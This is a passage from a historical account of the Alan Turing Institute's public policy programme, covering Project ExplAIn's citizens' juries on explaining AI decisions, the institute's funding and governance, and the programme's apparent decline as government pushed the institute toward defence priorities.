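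There is better evidence that government valued the guide than that project teams followed it. In 2021 the National AI Strategy called for the guide to be updated and expanded. Leslie had promised in June 2019 that a workbook with case studies and exercises would follow "shortly", but he and his colleagues produced a series of eight between 2021 and 2023. The Turing also adapted the governance framework for the Department for Business and Trade, according to the preface to its *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024).

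### Project ExplAIn

The fourth challenge was to contribute to the rules for everyone who uses AI. The main early project was Project ExplAIn, in which the Turing and the ICO wrote guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people affected. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had recommended this collaboration in their independent review of the British AI industry in October 2017, and the government gave the two bodies the task in April 2018, a month before the programme opened.

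Data protection law already gave people some rights when a computer alone made an important decision about them, such as whether they got a loan. They could ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", request human intervention and contest the decision. The law did not define a good explanation, so the project team asked the public.

The ICO commissioned two citizens' juries with a health research centre in Manchester. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a question before giving their views. One met in Coventry and the other in Manchester, over five days in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 members for each jury to reflect the population of England and its range of opinions on AI.

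The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution. For each, they could choose between three imaginary systems. One was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully, one was right 85% of the time with a partial explanation, and one was right 95% of the time with no explanation.

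No juror wanted explanations in every context. In the two medical cases, a majority chose the most accurate system. They wanted the right diagnosis or match quickly, and saw little use in an explanation of facts a patient could not change. For jobs and criminal justice, they mostly preferred one of the systems with explanations, because these would help people challenge a decision, do better next time or check for bias.

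ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledged that the choice between accuracy and explanation was artificial, because it is sometimes possible to explain a highly accurate system. The exercise also favoured accuracy. A system that gave a full explanation made 20 extra mistakes in every 100 decisions, and the exercise did not allow for mistakes that people would catch because they had an explanation. Some of the practitioners who later discussed the results doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves. The juries are therefore weak evidence that patients can do without explanations, although they are still good evidence that people want different things in different settings.

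These practitioners met at the Turing in March 2019 in three groups: data scientists, senior executives, and lawyers and data protection officers. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from private companies and only nine from the public sector. Some executives said organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost.

The ICO and the Turing had planned to publish the guidance in autumn 2019. A draft appeared only in December, with comments due by 24 January 2020, according to ICO (2020), and the final version followed in May. As CMS's *Explaining AI decisions* notes, it sets out six main types of explanation, which cover:

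- the reasons for a decision
- who is responsible for it
- the data behind it
- its fairness
- the system's safety and performance
- its impact

The juries probably influenced this list. After jurors gave different reasons for wanting explanations, the interim report proposed a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from. It also suggested that people who did not want the details of a complex decision might still want to know that somebody had checked the system was safe.

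*Explaining decisions made with AI* set out good practice but was not a binding statutory code. Organisations had to obey data protection law but could choose how (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020). The guidance is still on the ICO's website, with a notice that it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025.

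## Funding and place within the institute

The programme did some of its work for public bodies free because the Turing paid for it, so a council could get advice it could not afford to buy. But the programme had to share the Turing's money with many other activities, and much of that money came from the government that the programme was advising. The Turing drew on UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which has included EPSRC since 2018, and on funding calls for specific work.

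### Where the programme stood

The Alan Turing Institute organised its research mainly by field. Its *Annual Report 2020–21* names directors for nine research programmes: artificial intelligence, data-centric engineering, data science at scale, data science for science and humanities, defence and security, finance and economics, health and medical sciences, public policy, and urban analytics. A tenth director, the former chief executive Alan Wilson, was in charge of "special projects".

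The programmes drew on the same pool of people. Turing Fellows stayed at their universities, and the Turing paid for research there through grants. In 2019–20 it awarded £15.1 million to 12 of its 13 partner universities, including £1.8 million to Leeds.

A central research engineering team wrote software for several programmes. It helped forecast Arctic sea ice, for example, and checked artificial banking data for a trial by the financial regulator. From 2018 it also built "data safe havens", secure online environments for analysing sensitive data. Researchers choose one of five security levels, and the software sets up an environment to match. These havens were perhaps the closest the Turing came to the data facility that Margetts and Melham had proposed in 2016, although they had wanted theirs to be officially accredited.

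Margetts most likely answered to the institute's director, who by 2021 was Adrian Smith. The annual report describes an executive team, led by the director and supported by the programme directors, that ran the Turing from day to day. Programme directors also reported on performance to the board of 11 trustees. The five founding universities and EPSRC, the main public funder, appointed one trustee each, and these six always had to be a majority. Melham was one of the six in 2021.

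The Data Ethics Group worked mainly for the Turing itself, while the programme ran projects for outside bodies. By 2021 the annual report did not list the group among the advisory bodies. By then the programme had its own ethics researchers, and the Turing had set aside £2 million for work on safe and ethical AI, half of it from the AI company DeepMind. Ethics work seems to have moved from a committee to paid staff, though the group may have continued informally.

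### The Turing's money

Funders give core funding to the Turing as a whole, and the institute divides it among its activities. In 2019–20 the 13 universities paid £1 million each, while EPSRC's core grant for the year was only £2 million. Of the original £42 million, £20 million was for capital spending, and the Turing had received the rest by March 2020. A further £10 million was to last until March 2022. If the programme relied mainly on core funding in its second year, the universities probably paid for more of it than EPSRC did.

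The accounts for 2019–20 and 2020–21 give no separate figure for the programme. The balances carried over from 2018–19, the programme's first year, do not include a public policy fund either. The table shows what the Turing spent from its main research funds, rounded to the nearest £0.1 million.

| Fund | Purpose | 2019–20 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University partners | Research in general | £12.6m | £5.0m |
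| AI for science and government (ASG) | A UKRI research programme across several fields | £7.1m | £7.7m |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation | Data-centric engineering | £2.4m | £1.4m |
| Arts and Humanities Research Council | Living with Machines, a history project | £2.0m | £1.6m |
| GCHQ, through a subsidiary company | Defence and security | £1.3m | £2.9m |
| HSBC | Finance and economics | £1.0m | £0.9m |
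| Other research grants | Specific projects with charities, companies and departments | £3.0m | £4.4m |

The programme's costs could be in the first, second or last row, or in the Turing's general spending of about £4.5 million a year. In 2019–20 the Turing spent £10.7 million on an average of 182 employees, or about £59,000 each. At that rate, the team of seven who oversaw the early projects would have cost roughly £400,000 a year. This estimate leaves out the academics who did most of the research, so the whole programme certainly cost more, perhaps several times more.

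Three of the nine programmes had a large outside partner funding work in their field. The partner could withdraw, but while it stayed, the Turing could not spend the partner's money on anything else. Public policy had no such partner. Outside bodies funded some of its projects, including the Department for Education's review of machine learning in children's social care and UNDP's work on budget priorities, but this kind of funding lasts only as long as the project.

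### AI for science and government

ASG, announced in December 2018, is easy to mistake for the programme's budget because of its name. UKRI's *AI and Data Science for Engineering, Health and Government (ASG)* gives a total of £38.8 million for 2018 to 2023, and sets out five themes:

- digital twins, which are computer models of real objects such as buildings or jet engines
- health
- AI for science and engineering
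- the criminal justice system
- tools, practices and systems

Wilson was instrumental in securing the grant and led ASG until March 2021. ASG had its own management board, which included the theme leaders and EPSRC representatives. It also had an external advisory board under Wendy Hall, whose 2017 review had recommended Project ExplAIn.

Only one of the themes was mainly about government. It aimed to link data for policy development, which in criminal justice could mean joining records that the police, courts and prisons hold separately. The partners included the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice, Durham Constabulary and the National Crime Agency. Wilson's connections may help explain the choice of subject, since he also chaired the Home Office's Science Advisory Council, according to the Nuffield Foundation.

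Much of the rest funded work that had little to do with the programme. ASG paid half the cost of a £600,000 project with biology institutes in Norwich, studying questions such as how genes affect crop yields. It also paid for research with the Met Office on monitoring the environment, and supported urban analytics in Leeds. The Leeds Institute for Data Analytics (LIDA) describes a study, led by two Turing Fellows, of how health, education, travel and social care interact on a deprived estate in Bradford.

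The clearest link to the programme came later, through one of three two-year projects that the Turing started in 2020–21 across ASG's themes. "Shocks and resilience" used the experience of Covid-19 to develop data and tools to help local and national government prepare for future crises. In June 2023 the Turing published a white paper on using data science to make government decisions more robust after a crisis, and it lists the paper among the programme's own impacts. The subject and timing suggest that the paper came out of "Shocks and resilience", in which case some ASG money did reach the programme.

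The programme may have had other links to ASG funding. UKRI's list of ASG partners includes the Information Commissioner's Office, the Department for Education, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Office for National Statistics, all of which had worked with the programme. This is poor evidence of shared funding, because large public bodies can have several projects with the Turing at once. The models of police demand in Leeds would have suited the criminal justice theme, but it is unclear who paid for them. No published figure shows how much of the £38.8 million the programme received. It was probably a small part, because ASG spent between £7 million and £8 million a year on five themes and, later, three extra projects.

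### How independent it was

The best argument for this arrangement is that a team with no fees to earn can advise public bodies not to buy or build something, as Dorobantu did with systems for identifying children at risk. A consultancy hoping for a contract might have found this harder.

However, the review of children's social care, which a government department had paid for, was also cautious. This is only one case, but it suggests that academics can be frank with a paying client, perhaps because their careers depend more on their reputation among other academics than on repeat business. The greater benefit of core funding was probably that the programme could choose its questions and help bodies with no budget for research. It made limited use of the second advantage because few councils asked for help.

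Government both funded the work and used it. In 2019–20 at least 42% of the Turing's income came from the research councils and GCHQ. The pandemic made the Turing more dependent on the state, because each university's contribution fell from £1 million to £300,000 in October 2020 and EPSRC provided an extra £7.3 million, partly to cover the loss. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, government grants and contracts made up 59% of income in 2020–21 and 76% in 2024–25.

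The programme also worked closely with government day to day. It ran workshops for permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in their departments, and represented the UK on a Council of Europe committee on AI. This work gave its advice a better chance of being useful, but left the programme awkwardly placed to criticise the government, because a body that represents a government abroad is not fully independent of it. There is no sign that officials interfered with the programme's findings, but they could influence it more simply by changing what they wanted from the Turing as a whole.

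### After 2020

For several years the programme did well. By March 2021 it had overseen more than 40 projects, and more than 85 public bodies had asked it for advice. It later worked with Ofcom, the communications regulator, on a study that found that seven in ten Premier League footballers had received abuse on Twitter. In December 2024 the Turing announced that the Council of Europe had adopted a method developed by Turing researchers for assessing the risks of AI to human rights.

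During the same period the Turing was deciding to do fewer things, and it published a strategy called Turing 2.0 (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). It later explained that its earlier work had been too diffuse, "sometimes siloed in independent programmes", and that short-term core funding had held it back (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). This criticism applied to the whole structure in which the public policy programme had grown up, not to public policy in particular.

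An independent panel also wanted more focus. Its review, published by EPSRC (2024), recommended five more years of funding but also changes to governance and a set of focused programmes under a few "grand challenges". Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the panel had found clear value in the Turing's work. The government then provided £100 million of core funding. Even so, the Turing spent about £17 million more than it received in the two years to March 2025, so it also had financial reasons to cut projects.

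Both co-directors left in 2025. Margetts went in June, a month before Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, demanded that the Turing concentrate on defence, security, intelligence and "sovereign" AI (technology under the country's own control). His demand cannot have directly caused her departure, though she may have expected it. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* notes that the Turing had already begun its overhaul when Kyle made the demand, and that he acknowledged it was an independent body. In its report for 2024–25, the Alan Turing Institute (2025) wrote that the government had "challenged" it to do more on defence, and that it was proud to play its part.

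On 3 September 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of the programme's potential closure, which the departure of both co-directors seemed to suggest, and of the effect on the Turing's charitable mission. Lord Vallance (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, replied on 19 September that the Turing was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects. He said it was an independent organisation handling the consultations internally, and that the government would continue to ensure value for money. He did not mention the programme.

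The answer was legally correct, since the Turing is a charity and its trustees set its direction. But it came two months after another minister had told the Turing what to work on, and Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reports that future funding depended on "delivery of the vision". The state provides three-quarters of the institute's income, so the trustees could refuse such a request only by risking most of the institute. They could decide which projects to end, but had much less freedom over the general direction.

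The new direction became official in October 2025. Horton (2025), in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, listed its three areas as defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. The Turing had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. Public policy was not one of the three areas, although the Turing could still do some work for government within them.

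Both risks in the early arrangement had now come about. The Turing first chose to narrow its work, which threatened any programme outside the new priorities, and government then pushed those priorities towards defence. A partner like the Lloyd's Register Foundation might have kept the programme going for longer, but it might also have wanted work on its own interests, and few private funders have a strong reason to pay for advice to councils.

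Government pressure continued in 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026) reported on the review on 2 April. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

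The Turing does not appear to have announced that the programme has closed. The programme's pages were still online in spring 2026, but the newest item on its list of impacts was from February 2025, and the website's research menu began with defence, the environment and health. The programme had probably ended in practice by the end of 2026, though some of its projects may have continued elsewhere in the Turing or at universities.
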